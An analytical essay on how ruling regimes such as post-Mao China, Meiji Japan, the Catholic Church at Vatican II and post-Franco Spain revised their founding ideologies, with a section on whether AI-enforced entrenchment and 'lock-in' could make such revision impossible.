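# How Dominant Regimes Have Revised Their Founding Ideology, and Whether AI Could Prevent It

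## What it means for a regime to revise its founding ideology

Governments and churches often describe their founding principles as permanent. Some have later given up part of those principles and either stayed in power or managed the handover to their successors. After Mao Zedong's death, China's Communist Party dropped the planned economy. The samurai who overthrew Japan's shogun in 1868 had rallied behind a call to expel foreigners, but they kept the shogun's treaties with foreign powers. Catholic bishops at the Second Vatican Council (1962–65) endorsed a civil right to religious freedom, which nineteenth-century popes had attacked. In Spain, the political heirs of Francisco Franco, dictator until 1975, dismantled his one-party state.

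Spain is a clear example of the puzzle. In May 1958 Franco promulgated twelve principles and declared them "permanent and unalterable" by their own nature. His law, listed first among the fundamental laws in *Decreto 779/1967, de 20 de abril* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, Spain's official gazette, 1967), required every authority to observe the principles strictly and every office-holder to swear to them, and it voided any law that infringed them. One principle outlawed all political organisations outside the official system of representation. Twenty years later Spain had legal opposition parties and a constitution that repealed the 1958 law by name, and several of the politicians behind these changes had taken the oath.

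A regime is the group that holds power, together with the rules by which it chooses leaders and makes decisions. The Catholic Church has a regime, as states do, because it has a ruler, a procedure for electing him and its own body of law. A regime's founding ideology is the set of commitments it used to justify taking or holding power and treated as beyond ordinary dispute. A revision is a substantial change to those commitments by the regime's own leaders or institutions. Changes imposed by conquest or revolution don't count. Nazism, for example, fell because Germany lost a war, not because any Nazi body reconsidered it. Leaders often revise an ideology by reinterpreting a founding text, changing what it requires while professing loyalty to it.

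Entrenchment is any arrangement, such as Franco's clause voiding contrary laws, that aims to make a commitment or a ruler hard to remove. Lock-in is a much stronger condition, in which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to change for a very long time. Rulers have often attempted entrenchment, but nothing they built has come close to lock-in.

### A test for the cases

An episode counts as a revision if it meets three conditions:

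1. The rulers or institutions that made the change already held power before it.
2. They gave up a commitment that the regime had treated as fundamental.
3. The change lasted.

A change can reasonably be said to have lasted if successors who could have reversed it left it in place. Lenin's New Economic Policy of 1921, which let private trade back into Soviet Russia, did not last by this standard, since Stalin had ended it by the close of the decade. The second condition needs more care, because people who have dropped a commitment have every reason to say it was never essential. The evidence that matters is therefore whether the regime had previously punished dissent from the commitment, written it into basic law, or made people swear to it.

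It also matters whether a regime changed its means or its ends. A change of means keeps the goal and replaces the method. The *Charter Oath of 1868*, the five-point programme of Japan's new government, is openly of this kind, calling for knowledge to be sought all over the world "so as to strengthen the foundations of imperial rule". A change of ends replaces the goal itself, as seems to have happened in Spain after Franco. *Comparación de las leyes franquistas con la Constitución española actual*, a side-by-side reading of Spanish laws, pairs Franco's principle that individual interests must always yield to the common good of the nation with the first article of the 1978 constitution, which makes liberty, justice, equality and political pluralism the highest values of the state.

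Some revisions change a regime's slogans but leave everyone's obligations the same. China's National People's Congress made both this kind of change and a real one on the same day, in its *1993 Amendments to the PRC Constitution* (1993). It changed the national goal from a socialist country "with a high level of culture and democracy" to one that is "prosperous, powerful, democratic and culturally advanced", which altered nobody's duties. But it also removed the sentence that committed the state to a planned economy, wrote "socialist market economy" in its place, and deleted the ban on disrupting the state economic plan. State enterprises no longer had a constitutional duty to fulfil that plan. Asking whether anyone may now do something that was an offence the day before can help distinguish a real change from a new slogan.

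The line between means and ends is less firm than this suggests. Central planning began as a method for building socialism, but for many communists it became part of what socialism meant. A determined reformer can nearly always do the reverse and reclassify an old end as a means that is no longer useful. This is another reason to look at how the regime acted before the change and to discount the explanations it gives afterwards.

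### Four cases, each disputable

| Case | What the regime gave up | What it kept | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| China after Mao | Central planning; the people's communes | Communist Party rule; Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought as official doctrine | Senior party leaders, with parliament amending the constitution |
| Meiji Japan | The call to expel foreigners | The emperor as the source of authority | Leaders from the victorious domains and the court, in the emperor's name |
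| Catholic Church at the Second Vatican Council | Support for state coercion in matters of religion | The belief that Catholicism is the one true religion | The bishops by vote, with the pope's approval |
| Spain after Franco | The ban on political parties; the official Catholic state | The monarchy; the indivisible unity of Spain | The king Franco had chosen, his ministers, Franco's own parliament, then the voters |

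None of the four is a clean example.

China easily meets the test of continuity, since the same party governed throughout, but it is less clear whether it gave up anything fundamental. In *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles*, a speech he gave as he was becoming the country's dominant leader, Deng Xiaoping (1979) insisted on the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the party, and Marxism-Leninism with Mao Zedong Thought. He said that none of this was new and that the leadership had restored Mao's thought to its original features. He also argued that failing to concentrate on modernisation would itself be a departure from Marxism. By his own account, then, Deng revised nothing. But until 1993 the constitution made planning a basic feature of the state and disrupting the plan unlawful. Planning was therefore more than a policy, and giving it up counts as a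 revision of the founding ideology, though it changed the regime's means and not its central claim to rule.

Japan is a difficult case because its new rulers dropped their anti-Western aim before they had ever governed by it, so a sceptic could fairly call the change a broken campaign promise. *Exploring Japanese History* recounts that troops from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū seized the imperial palace in Kyoto in January 1868. Before then, people had often expressed anti-Western feeling in a slogan that Lumen Learning's *The Meiji Restoration* translates as "revere the Emperor, expel the barbarians". Yet in a proclamation of the same year, included in *Establishment of the Meiji Government*, the new rulers declared themselves compelled to keep up friendly relations under the shogun's treaties, and they invited foreign representatives to attend at court. The case still belongs here because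 the call to expel the barbarians had helped to justify the seizure of power, and because abandoning it might have cost the new rulers their own supporters. On the second condition, though, Japan is the weakest of the four cases.

Spain is an imperfect case for the opposite reason. The commitment was clearly fundamental, and the change has lasted, but Franco's regime, both the ruling group and its rules, ended. Legal continuity survived, because each step of the change used the procedures of the one before. Whether to call that a revision or an orderly end to the regime is partly a matter of taste. Spain meets the first condition only in that people already in office made the decisive moves through the old institutions.

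The Catholic Church denies that it reversed itself on religious freedom. The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) declared a right to immunity from coercion in religion, in public as well as in private. The bishops also wrote that this left untouched the traditional doctrine on the duty of individuals and societies toward the one true Church, and that they meant to develop the teaching of recent popes. Pope Benedict XVI gave the fullest official account of how these claims fit together in *Address of His Holiness Benedict XVI to the Roman Curia* (2005). He argued that the Church's principles are permanent but that its decisions about changing circumstances, such as its stance toward particular forms of liberalism, can change. He added that a council has no mandate to write the Church a new constitution. He did grant that the bishops had "reviewed or even corrected certain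 historical decisions", in what he called an "apparent discontinuity".

Catholics still disagree about whether the declaration contradicts earlier teaching. Catholic World Report's *Dignitatis Humanae and Social Kingship, Part One* (2026) argues that it does not. The article concedes that flatly rejecting the very idea of a Catholic state would have been a contradiction, but maintains that the bishops did not do this. The text supports that reading, since it allows a state to give one religion special recognition as long as everyone keeps their freedom. Still, popes had condemned state neutrality and open worship for other faiths in formal lists of errors, and the bishops then told governments to guarantee religious freedom in law. According to Vatican News' *Dignitatis humanae council affirms right to religious liberty* (2020), 1,997 of the 2,222 bishops present voted to take the draft as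 the basis for the final text, after Pope Paul VI intervened to order the vote. The theological question can stay open here, because a correction this large satisfies the second condition whatever the bishops prefer to call it.

The cases suggest a trade-off between how much of its ideology a regime gives up and whether it survives. Spain's rulers gave up the most, and only their regime disappeared. The Chinese party and the Church gave up less, described what they gave up as inessential, and survived. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but all of these revisions were partial. Each left something large in place, and the reformers pointed to it when accused of betrayal.

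Revision also has no natural direction. A regime founded on the rights of its citizens could discard them by the same means that Franco's heirs used to introduce them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable. It accepts that some stability may be desirable, for instance to protect basic human rights. It also finds it plausible that a good institution would resist every source of change except a few that the institution endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. On this view, it is worth protecting the capacity to correct mistakes, which is narrower than a general openness to change.

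### When machines do the interpreting and enforcing

Franco's unalterable principles depended on people to interpret and enforce them. The second principle tied Spanish legislation to the doctrine of the Catholic Church. When the bishops in Rome endorsed religious freedom, Franco's government amended its own charter of rights to match, citing the second principle as a reason in the preamble printed in the Boletín Oficial del Estado. The permanent text now required a change because its authorised interpreters had changed their minds. Enforcement also depended on officials. A clause that voids contrary laws has no effect until a judge, minister or deputy acts on it, and after Franco's death too few of the people in those posts wanted to.

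In AI-enforced entrenchment, AI systems replace people in interpreting the rules, watching for violations or applying force. The historical record alone can't show whether the conditions that made revision possible would survive if AI systems interpreted and enforced a ruler's values.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a full version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power that wanted to fix a constitution permanently would train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then build its military and police machines to obey the constitution, block attempts to build disloyal machines, and refer unclear cases to that system. MacAskill compares this to Americans being able to summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they had meant, with no need for a Supreme Court to interpret them. Such a system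 would prevent bishops from changing the meaning of the text and deputies from declining to apply it.

The scheme assumes artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same assumption, though they think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. They discuss what would be feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to try it. They also list what has unsettled states in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and internal rebellion. Much of that list concerns how regimes fall. A regime can also revise its ideology while staying in power, and the reasons for thinking that AI could prevent a coup don't automatically apply to that case.

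Their definition of lock-in is more exact than the everyday one. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course. Global value lock-in is the special case in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. The three writers reject an earlier definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Calling a change impossible raises the question of who is unable to make it, and that has no clear answer when rulers can create beings that don't want the change. The writers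 admit that their own definition has a drawback, because it puts a rash decision in the same class as the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen to an argument.

MacAskill calls this the best definition available but still finds the term awkward. It suggests that change is impossible, whereas in some of the scenarios that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never do. There is also no sharp point at which uncertainty stops being "notable". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that history might easily not have produced, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably alter how good the future is. His preference matters for the study of revision because Deng and Paul VI could also have left things as they were, and for a ruler in that position the obstacle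 to change is a lack of motive.

The principles Franco declared permanent lasted twenty years, while Forethought's essay is about effects that might last as long as civilisation. MacAskill connects these timescales with what he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a government that can secure itself for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then forty. It may at first protect only its hold on power and fix particular laws later. China's party held power for decades while its economic doctrine changed. In MacAskill's sequence, rulers who have secured their power could still make that kind of revision until they hand the doctrine itself over to AI.

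## China after Mao: successors who kept the party and dropped the planned economy

Mao Zedong died in September 1976, ten years into the Cultural Revolution, a campaign in which he urged students and workers to overthrow party officials he accused of restoring capitalism. His theory held that China would need such upheavals repeatedly. Within a month, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, and senior colleagues arrested four leading radicals, including Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, whom the party called the Gang of Four. The people most likely to defend Mao's last policies were in custody before the party openly criticised those policies.

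In March 1993, more than sixteen years after the arrests, an amendment removed central planning from the constitution. Throughout those years, the leaders maintained that they were upholding Mao Zedong Thought.

### Turning Mao's method against Mao's policies

Hua wanted to move away from the Cultural Revolution, but he owed his position to Mao, who had started it. In February 1977 the main party newspapers printed an editorial promising to uphold every policy decision Mao had made and obey every instruction he had given. The promise, nicknamed the "two whatevers", became the standard proof that Hua was a dogmatist. On the usual account, he meant it to freeze Mao's policies and keep out Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed in April 1976.

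In *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, the China scholars Teiwes and Sun (2023) reject both charges. They cite an internal party document showing that the leadership had decided on 6 January, a month before the editorial, to bring Deng back, and note that the phrase vanished from the press within eleven days. They think Hua professed loyalty to Mao to keep the country calm while he moved away from Mao's policies. Hua (1978) gave a similar explanation in *Speech at the Closing Session of the Central Committee Work Conference*, saying he had feared that the campaign against the Gang of Four would damage Mao's image too, and that he now thought the wording too absolute. Hua was apologising to his colleagues, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the dates support his account.

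Deng offered a more flexible formula in the spring of 1977, under which the party should understand Mao's thought "comprehensively and accurately", as a system. The party leadership decided what that system required and, as Teiwes and Sun point out, could use the formula to justify any policy.

The best-known step came on 11 May 1978, when Guangming Daily published *Practice Is the Sole Criterion of Truth*. The article had several authors. Hu Deping counts among them his father, Hu Yaobang, a senior official whom radicals had persecuted during the Cultural Revolution. The article began with Marx's claim that people must prove the truth of their ideas in practice, and quoted Mao in support: "The criterion of truth can only be social practice." It argued that a theory can't prove itself, just as a plaintiff's accusation can't prove its own case. It then gave examples of the founders correcting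 themselves. Marx and Engels conceded in 1872 that parts of the *Communist Manifesto* were out of date. Mao reprinted some of his 1955 notes in 1958 and withdrew a claim that socialism had already won its basic victory in 1955. Since Mao had tested and corrected his own words, a loyal follower could hardly object to testing and correcting them too.

The argument ranks Mao's advice about method above his decisions about communes or class struggle, which bad results can overturn. The advice is summed up in "seek truth from facts", an old Chinese phrase that he had made into a party slogan. Deng (1981), in *Remarks on Successive Drafts of the "Resolution on Certain Questions"*, said that Mao's mistakes "consisted in violations of his own correct ideas". The weak point is that somebody has to decide what a policy has produced and how long to wait before judging it, and in China that was once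 again the party leadership. The 1978 argument also exempted the basic principles of Marxism, on which it allowed no wavering.

Teiwes and Sun think the article became famous partly by accident. Its principal author told them he had expected it only to make a few people unhappy. But Wang Dongxing, the leader responsible for propaganda, reacted harshly. Party intellectuals looked down on Wang as a simple-minded bodyguard and found ways around his orders. After about seven weeks of conflict, his effort to stop the debate had largely failed.

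The dispute reached the wider leadership at a work conference that opened in November 1978 and lasted more than a month. The leaders first agreed to clear officials and protesters whom the party had wrongly condemned, and the delegates took up the question of truth only afterwards. Some participants believed that the new theory had made these rehabilitations possible, but Teiwes and Sun argue that the theorists won backing because officials wanted justice for purged colleagues. By persecuting so many senior party members and leaving many of them alive, Mao had created a constituency for revision inside the party. The Third Plenum, the Central Committee meeting from which the party dates its reforms, followed in December. There the Committee dropped the slogan "Take class struggle as the key link" and made economic modernisation the party's main work.

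### What officials saw abroad

In 1978 Hua's government also sent officials to see how other economies worked. Vice-Premier Gu Mu led the most important group through France, Switzerland, Belgium, Denmark and West Germany in May and June. He reported to the Politburo that Western Europe was far ahead in technology and that its governments and banks were eager to do business. Officials who had visited Hong Kong and Macau proposed setting up export zones just across the border. Deng went to Japan in October, toured a Nissan factory, and said he now understood what modernisation meant.

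Another delegation went to Yugoslavia, which the party had for years denounced as capitalist because its enterprises managed themselves and sold their goods on markets. The delegation concluded that the country was socialist.

These reports are evidence of both what the travellers learned and what their superiors were ready to hear. Hua and his colleagues already wanted foreign technology, and they learned from Gu Mu's findings how to get it. The conclusion about Yugoslavia seems more significant for the ideology because it widened the definition of socialism, which China didn't need to do just to buy machinery.

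### Household farming, from Anhui to the whole country

Farming gave the reformers their most persuasive results. Since the late 1950s peasants had worked in communes, which were divided into production teams about the size of a village. A team could not easily monitor how hard each member worked, so a family gained little from working harder. Under what became the household responsibility system, the team assigned land to each family, and the family kept what it grew beyond what it owed.

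In late 1978, after a severe drought, peasants in Anhui province turned to this arrangement to survive. The draft decision on agriculture that the Third Plenum approved forbade teams to contract production to households. The government then made exceptions, at first only for poor, remote and mountainous areas. Sun and Chen's *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* reports that about 1 per cent of the country's production teams had converted by the end of 1979, compared with about 10 per cent in Anhui. By the end of 1983 the national share was 98 per cent. The central leadership accepted household contracts as a form of socialism in January 1982, when much of the countryside was already using them.

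Families received the right to use the land but did not own it outright. *China's Household Responsibility System in Contemporary China II* (Meng, 2024) calls this split ownership, with property rights divided between the state, the collective and the household. This arrangement let the party abandon collective farming without defending private landownership.

Farm output grew by 7.7 per cent a year between 1978 and 1984, compared with 2.9 per cent a year from 1952 to 1978. Household farming's share of this growth is hard to measure because the state also raised the average price it paid for farm produce by 22 per cent in 1979, and fertiliser became much more plentiful. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), the economist Justin Lin tried to separate these causes by comparing provinces that had switched to household farming at different speeds. He credited the end of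 collective farming with about half of the growth in output from 1978 to 1984.

Zhun Xu, a critic of this estimate, pointed out in 2012 that Lin had measured each province's adoption at the end of the year but its crops over the whole year, so some of the growth credited to the reform might have come before it. When Xu used the previous year's adoption rate, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Sun and Chen reran the analysis using earlier bad weather to predict which provinces would switch, and found a significant positive effect. Their method assumes that last year's drought affected this year's harvest only by pushing villages towards household farming. This may not hold, since a province hit by drought might also have received relief supplies. Estimates in other studies they review range from under a fifth of the rise in crop value to nearly four-fifths of the rise in productivity.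 Household farming probably helped a good deal, but "about half" is one estimate in a wide range.

When China's leaders made their decision, they had good harvests and could disown the local trials if anything went wrong, but they had none of these calculations.

Similar household contracts had appeared across China after the famine of 1959–61, which followed Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation in the Great Leap Forward. Deng defended them in 1962, but Mao opposed them and the government suppressed them. The obvious difference by 1978 was that Mao was dead. This suggests that a successful trial won't change a doctrine while the doctrine's author can still veto the change, though one comparison can't prove much. Cross-national evidence on leaders' deaths offers a broader test.

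### Condemning the Cultural Revolution in Mao's name

By 1980 the Chinese Communist Party's policies had moved so far from Mao's that its leaders needed an agreed account of him. The Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of Our Party* (1981) called the Cultural Revolution the most severe setback since the People's Republic was founded, held Mao chiefly responsible, and said his campaign had "brought catastrophe to the Party, the state and the whole people".

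The committee preserved Mao's authority by defining Mao Zedong Thought so as to leave out his errors. It described the doctrine as a body of principles that experience had confirmed, "a crystallization of the collective wisdom" of the party, to which many leaders had contributed. It could therefore call Mao's theory of continued revolution "obviously inconsistent" with Mao Zedong Thought. This definition let the party admit that Mao had been wrong without admitting any error in the doctrine, because it would exclude anything that turned out to be mistaken. The committee named "seek truth from facts" first among the parts of the doctrine's "living soul". It also separated Mao's errors from the crimes of Jiang Qing and of his former deputy Lin Biao, who it said had acted behind his back.

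Deng's talks with the drafters show how deliberate this was. In March 1980 he told them that affirming Mao's historical role was the most essential point. In June he sent back a draft, complaining that its tone was "too depressing". Some 4,000 officials discussed a later version that autumn. Chen Yun, another veteran leader, suggested adding a review of the twenty-eight years before 1949 to give the party a better basis for affirming Mao's contribution. The final text opens with such a review and concludes that Mao's merits were primary and his errors secondary. Deng also refused to declare the party congress of 1969 illegitimate. He asked how the party could have overthrown the Gang of Four if it had ceased to exist during the Cultural Revolution.

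Deng's reasons were political. He said that exaggerating Mao's mistakes would discredit the party and the state, and that old workers and poorer peasants would not be satisfied without a proper appraisal of Mao. Suettinger (2017), in *Negotiating History*, treats the resolution as one of the most important cases of the party manipulating history. That seems fair, given how openly Deng discussed the effect he wanted. Even so, party leaders went further than most ruling parties have by stating in writing that their founder was chiefly to blame for a national disaster.

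### Did a reformer defeat a dogmatist?

The Chinese Communist Party also used the resolution to condemn Hua. The Central Committee accused him of promoting the "two whatevers", trying to suppress the debate about truth, delaying the return of purged officials and fostering a personality cult around himself. Deng insisted on naming him, because otherwise there would be "no apparent reason for changing his post". Hua lost the party chairmanship at the same meeting. The usual story that Deng was a reformer who defeated a dogmatic Hua is largely the winners' account.

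The historian Joseph Torigian has used newly available evidence to challenge this account. In his doctoral dissertation, *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion*, he argues that prestige and personal ties decide power struggles in one-party states because their institutions are weak. In The Diplomat's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022), Torigian writes that Hua supported the key early elements of reform and that Hua's greatest weakness was a lack of revolutionary prestige. A reviewer in China Books Review similarly credits Hua with laying the groundwork for China's economic reconstruction.

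Torigian describes the contest between Deng and Hua in the Democracy Paradox interview *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*. Deng had helped direct one of the decisive campaigns of the civil war, and the army's commanders respected him for it. Hua had joined the party much later and had risen quickly during the Cultural Revolution, which the veterans hated. Deng paid little attention to what rules the party had, and at one point met dozens of people while Hua was overseas. Hua headed both the party and the military, and prominent figures urged him to fight, but he decided not to put the party through another internal war.

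Hua's own words fit this account better than they fit the charges. In December 1978 he asked officials to stop calling him "Wise Leader", to address their reports to the Central Committee instead of to him, and to publish less praise of him. But he had already accepted such treatment for two years.

The revisionist account has weaknesses. Teiwes and Sun, who reach similar conclusions, rely heavily on interviews conducted decades later, some of them with relatives and allies of the people involved. Torigian warns that insiders often misread events. He also grants that leaders who agreed China had to change differed over the extent and speed of reform. Hua had been a prominent promoter of collective agriculture, so household farming might well have spread more slowly under him. But the party has an obvious interest in the old account, and Teiwes and Sun report that it has quietly dropped its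 claims that Hua blocked Deng's return or tried to make the "two whatevers" its guiding ideology.

Torigian argues that both contenders wanted to leave the Cultural Revolution behind, and that Deng won mainly because of his war record and his hold over the army, not because he had the better programme. If he is right, someone with the same advantages and worse ideas might also have won and set China's course.

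### From an "early phase" of socialism to a market economy

After rejecting the Cultural Revolution, the Chinese Communist Party still had to decide how much private business socialism could allow. In its 1981 resolution, the party had noted in passing that China's socialist system was "still in its early phase of development". At the party congress of October 1987, Zhao Ziyang, then the party's leader, turned this remark into the doctrine that China was in the "primary stage of socialism", which would last at least a hundred years from the 1950s. He argued that the country could use markets and private firms during this stage because its first task was to escape poverty. The argument drew on Marx, who had expected socialism to grow out of an advanced capitalist economy, which China had never had. The party kept communism as its final goal but postponed it beyond the lifetime of anyone then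 in charge.

After 1989, conservatives in the party pushed back against the reforms. Early in 1992 Deng, aged 87 and holding no formal office, toured the south to revive them. He argued that planning and markets were both economic tools, and that neither made a country socialist or capitalist. That October the party congress adopted the "socialist market economy" as its goal, and parliament wrote it into the constitution five months later.

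### Limits and reversals

Deng had set the limits of the revision in March 1979. At a conference on theory, some participants had moved from criticizing Mao's errors to attacking the regime's established practices. Deng responded with the Four Cardinal Principles, which put party rule and the official doctrine beyond challenge. People could treat practice as the sole test of truth when judging economic policy, but not when judging the party's right to rule. The liberal theorist Su Shaozhi complained that Deng had now "whatevered" Mao himself. Two years later the Chinese Communist Party declared that any word or deed undermining the four principles "cannot be tolerated".

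In the spring of 1989 crowds filled central Beijing to demand political freedom and an end to corruption. Deng and other elders sent in the army. One general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but others obeyed. The soldiers killed at least several hundred people, and possibly thousands. Zhao Ziyang, who had opposed martial law, spent most of the rest of his life under house arrest. On 9 June Deng told army commanders that the reform policies and the four principles had both been right, and that the party had erred by not upholding the principles consistently enough.

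The party's promise to restrain its leaders has lasted less well than its economic revision. In 1981 the Central Committee said it had decided to end "virtually lifelong tenure" for leading officials, and the 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed that limit with only two votes against, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023.

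Torigian thinks Xi's break with Deng's era was smaller than it looks. Deng dominated China without being president or party chairman, so a term limit on the presidency would not have constrained him. Torigian says in the Democracy Paradox interview that the Politburo Standing Committee did not even meet in the 1980s, because Deng didn't want to give other elders a chance to speak. Torigian considers Xi more of an institution-builder than Deng. He also disagrees with the common description of Xi's rule as a Maoist revival, because he thinks Xi considers the Cultural Revolution a complete disaster and wants to prevent another. Critics reply that Xi's methods, including his demand for constant struggle, reproduce some of the worst features of the Cultural Revolution.

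The party has kept its official verdict on Mao. An account of party history carried by China Daily (2026) still presents the 1981 resolution as an achievement and quotes Deng on the value of learning from "mistakes and defeats". Most of the economic revision has survived too. The party has not restored the communes or the constitutional ban on disrupting the state plan, although Xi has extended the party's presence in private companies and the state's role in directing investment. In July 2024 the Central Committee set 2035 as the date for completing a "high-standard socialist market economy", and a law to protect private business took effect in May 2025.

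## Meiji Japan: anti-foreign rebels who adopted foreign institutions

The men who seized power in Japan in 1868 had less doctrine to work around than China's reformers, whose founder had left volumes of instructions. The Japanese emperor was only fifteen, and the rebels' ideology was largely contained in the slogan "Revere the emperor, expel the barbarians." They dropped the second half almost at once.

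The Tokugawa family had ruled Japan as shoguns, or military commanders, since 1603. Some 250 to 300 domains kept their own lords, armies and taxes, and the emperor in Kyoto had almost no power. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. In 1858, without the emperor's consent, the shogunate signed treaties that exempted Westerners from Japanese courts and gave up Japan's freedom to set its own tariffs. Critics who adopted the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians" could accuse the shogun of both bypassing the emperor and giving in to foreigners.

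The cry caught on among lower-ranking samurai, the hereditary warriors who staffed the domain governments. It mattered most in Satsuma and Chōshū, two large south-western domains with an old grievance against the Tokugawa. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, explains that such men were capable because they did much of the work of government, and frustrated because their inherited rank kept them out of the posts where lords and ministers made decisions. Satsuma had grown rich on sugar and smuggling, Chōshū on coastal trade, and economic reform in both domains had given able junior samurai more influence than their rank normally allowed.

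The lords themselves increasingly favoured opening the country. *Ideology and Economic Change* (Ma and Rubin, 2023) reports that 34 of the 54 lords whom the shogunate consulted in 1853 wanted to keep it closed. By 1857 only seven of 34 did, and 20 favoured opening it. Hostility to foreigners was becoming a cause for people outside the leadership and gave them a respectable reason to attack those in power.

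### Two bombardments

Emperor Kōmei wanted the foreigners gone, and in 1863 his court pressed the shogunate into setting 25 June as the date for expelling them. The shogunate had warned that the West was too strong and did not intend to act on the date. The Chōshū domain did act on it, firing on Western ships in the Shimonoseki strait from its shore batteries.

Satsuma's conflict with Britain began in September 1862, when its samurai killed a British merchant, Charles Richardson, who had failed to make way for their lord's father on the road. When Satsuma refused to hand over the killers, a British squadron bombarded its capital, Kagoshima, in August 1863 and burned part of the city. In September 1864 British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed Chōshū's batteries and landed troops to carry off the guns.

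Both domains' governments survived, so their leaders could learn from the defeats. Satsuma paid an indemnity, began buying British ships and weapons, and in 1865 sent students to Britain. Ma and Rubin treat the defeats as the point when hostility turned to admiration. That is broadly right, though the change was more gradual than this suggests. Within days of opening fire in 1863, Chōshū had secretly sent five young samurai to London. One of them, Itō Hirobumi, had helped to burn down the unfinished British legation that January. He hurried home in 1864 to tell his superiors that they could not win, but they fought anyway. Some people in Chōshū evidently saw expulsion as a long-term goal that would first require foreign guns.

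Kōmei approved the treaties in November 1865, while foreign warships lay at anchor near Osaka. After that, nobody could claim to be obeying the emperor by attacking foreigners. But the slogan was still useful against the shogun. In 1866 Satsuma and Chōshū, until recently enemies, made a secret alliance. Kōmei died in January 1867 and his son, the Meiji emperor, succeeded him. A year later the allies carried out their coup, and they won the civil war that followed.

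The bombardments had not changed the minds of many of their followers. In March 1868 soldiers from Tosa, an allied domain, killed eleven French sailors at Sakai, near Osaka. The new government condemned twenty of the soldiers to death by ritual suicide, and eleven had died before the French captain asked for a halt. Five years earlier the same killings might have made them heroes. The death sentences are better evidence of a real revision than any proclamation, because the government was now executing its own men for acting on its slogan.

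### The reversal in office

In April 1868 the emperor swore the Charter Oath, which promised to seek knowledge throughout the world. Its wording was vague enough for nearly everyone to accept, but the measures that followed were more specific.

The government first dealt with the domains, including those that had brought it to power. The lords formally returned their lands to the emperor in July 1869 but stayed on as governors. In August 1871 the government abolished the domains and appointed governors of its own. Expecting resistance, it had already placed troops from Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa under imperial command. Every lord complied. Yamada, following the historian Hiroki Ochiai, attributes this largely to debt: more than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years'. The government took over the debts and gave the lords pensions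 and noble titles. Only Shimazu Hisamitsu, who ruled Satsuma, complained in public. He believed, with some justification, that his own servants had betrayed him.

In December 1871 about half of the top leadership left for the United States and Europe on the Iwakura Mission, led by the court noble Iwakura Tomomi. They hoped to begin renegotiating the treaties but made no progress, and they spent most of their time inspecting factories, schools, parliaments and armies. The mission returned in September 1873.

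The leaders had abolished the domains before they left on this tour. While they were away, their colleagues announced universal schooling in 1872 and conscription in January 1873. The tour therefore doesn't explain these reforms, but it had a clearer effect on priorities. The travellers came home convinced that Japan was too weak for military ventures abroad, and in October 1873 they blocked a plan that would probably have led to war with Korea. Saigō Takamori, the Satsuma general who had commanded the emperor's forces in 1868, resigned in protest.

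The government gave up the ban on Christianity more grudgingly. The Tokugawa had outlawed the religion in the early seventeenth century, and the day after the Charter Oath the new rulers put up notice boards repeating the prohibition. They then deported more than 3,000 villagers from Urakami, near Nagasaki, whose families had practised the faith in secret for over two centuries. Several hundred died in exile. Western governments protested, and the Iwakura Mission heard the complaint repeatedly on its travels. In February 1873 the government took the boards down, explaining that everyone already knew what was written on them. It let the exiles go home without announcing a change of policy. Freedom of religious belief became law only with the constitution of 1889, which granted it "within limits not prejudicial to peace and order".

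The new rulers had come to power by denouncing the shogun's dealings with foreigners, but they needed expertise and employed the staff who had handled those dealings. The shogunate had trained many officials in Western subjects, and Yamada describes how they returned to Tokyo to serve as junior policy makers.

### How the samurai lost their income

The samurai and their families made up about 5 per cent of the population, and most lived on hereditary stipends that the government had taken over from the domains. *The Samurai Bond*, by Basco and Tang, puts the cost at between a quarter and a third of government spending in the 1870s, and Yamada puts it at more than 30 per cent. Samurai Archives, an online reference work, cites a textbook by the historian Andrew Gordon that puts it at as much as half of state revenue around 1873. The estimates may differ partly because Gordon compares the stipends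 with revenue, while the others compare them with spending. On any of these figures, the government could hardly keep paying the stipends if it also wanted railways and a modern army.

Samurai had lost much of their income before the compulsory exchange of 1876, the best-known step. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, estimates that the shogun's own retainers had lost 82 per cent of their stipends by January 1870. Those who followed the Tokugawa family to its reduced domain at Shizuoka received on average 10.9 *koku* of rice a year (a *koku* is about 180 litres), barely enough to keep a family alive. Other domains made their own cuts, which fell hardest on senior retainers. By the time the domains were abolished in 1871, samurai other than the lords had lost 44 per cent of their stipends. Nakamura points out that these cuts were deeper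 than the central government's later ones.

In December 1873, the central government began offering anyone with a stipend below 100 *koku* a lump sum to surrender it, half in cash and half in government bonds, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend( 25Yen)*. The government opened the offer to all samurai in 1874, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In August 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds, worth about 174 million yen.

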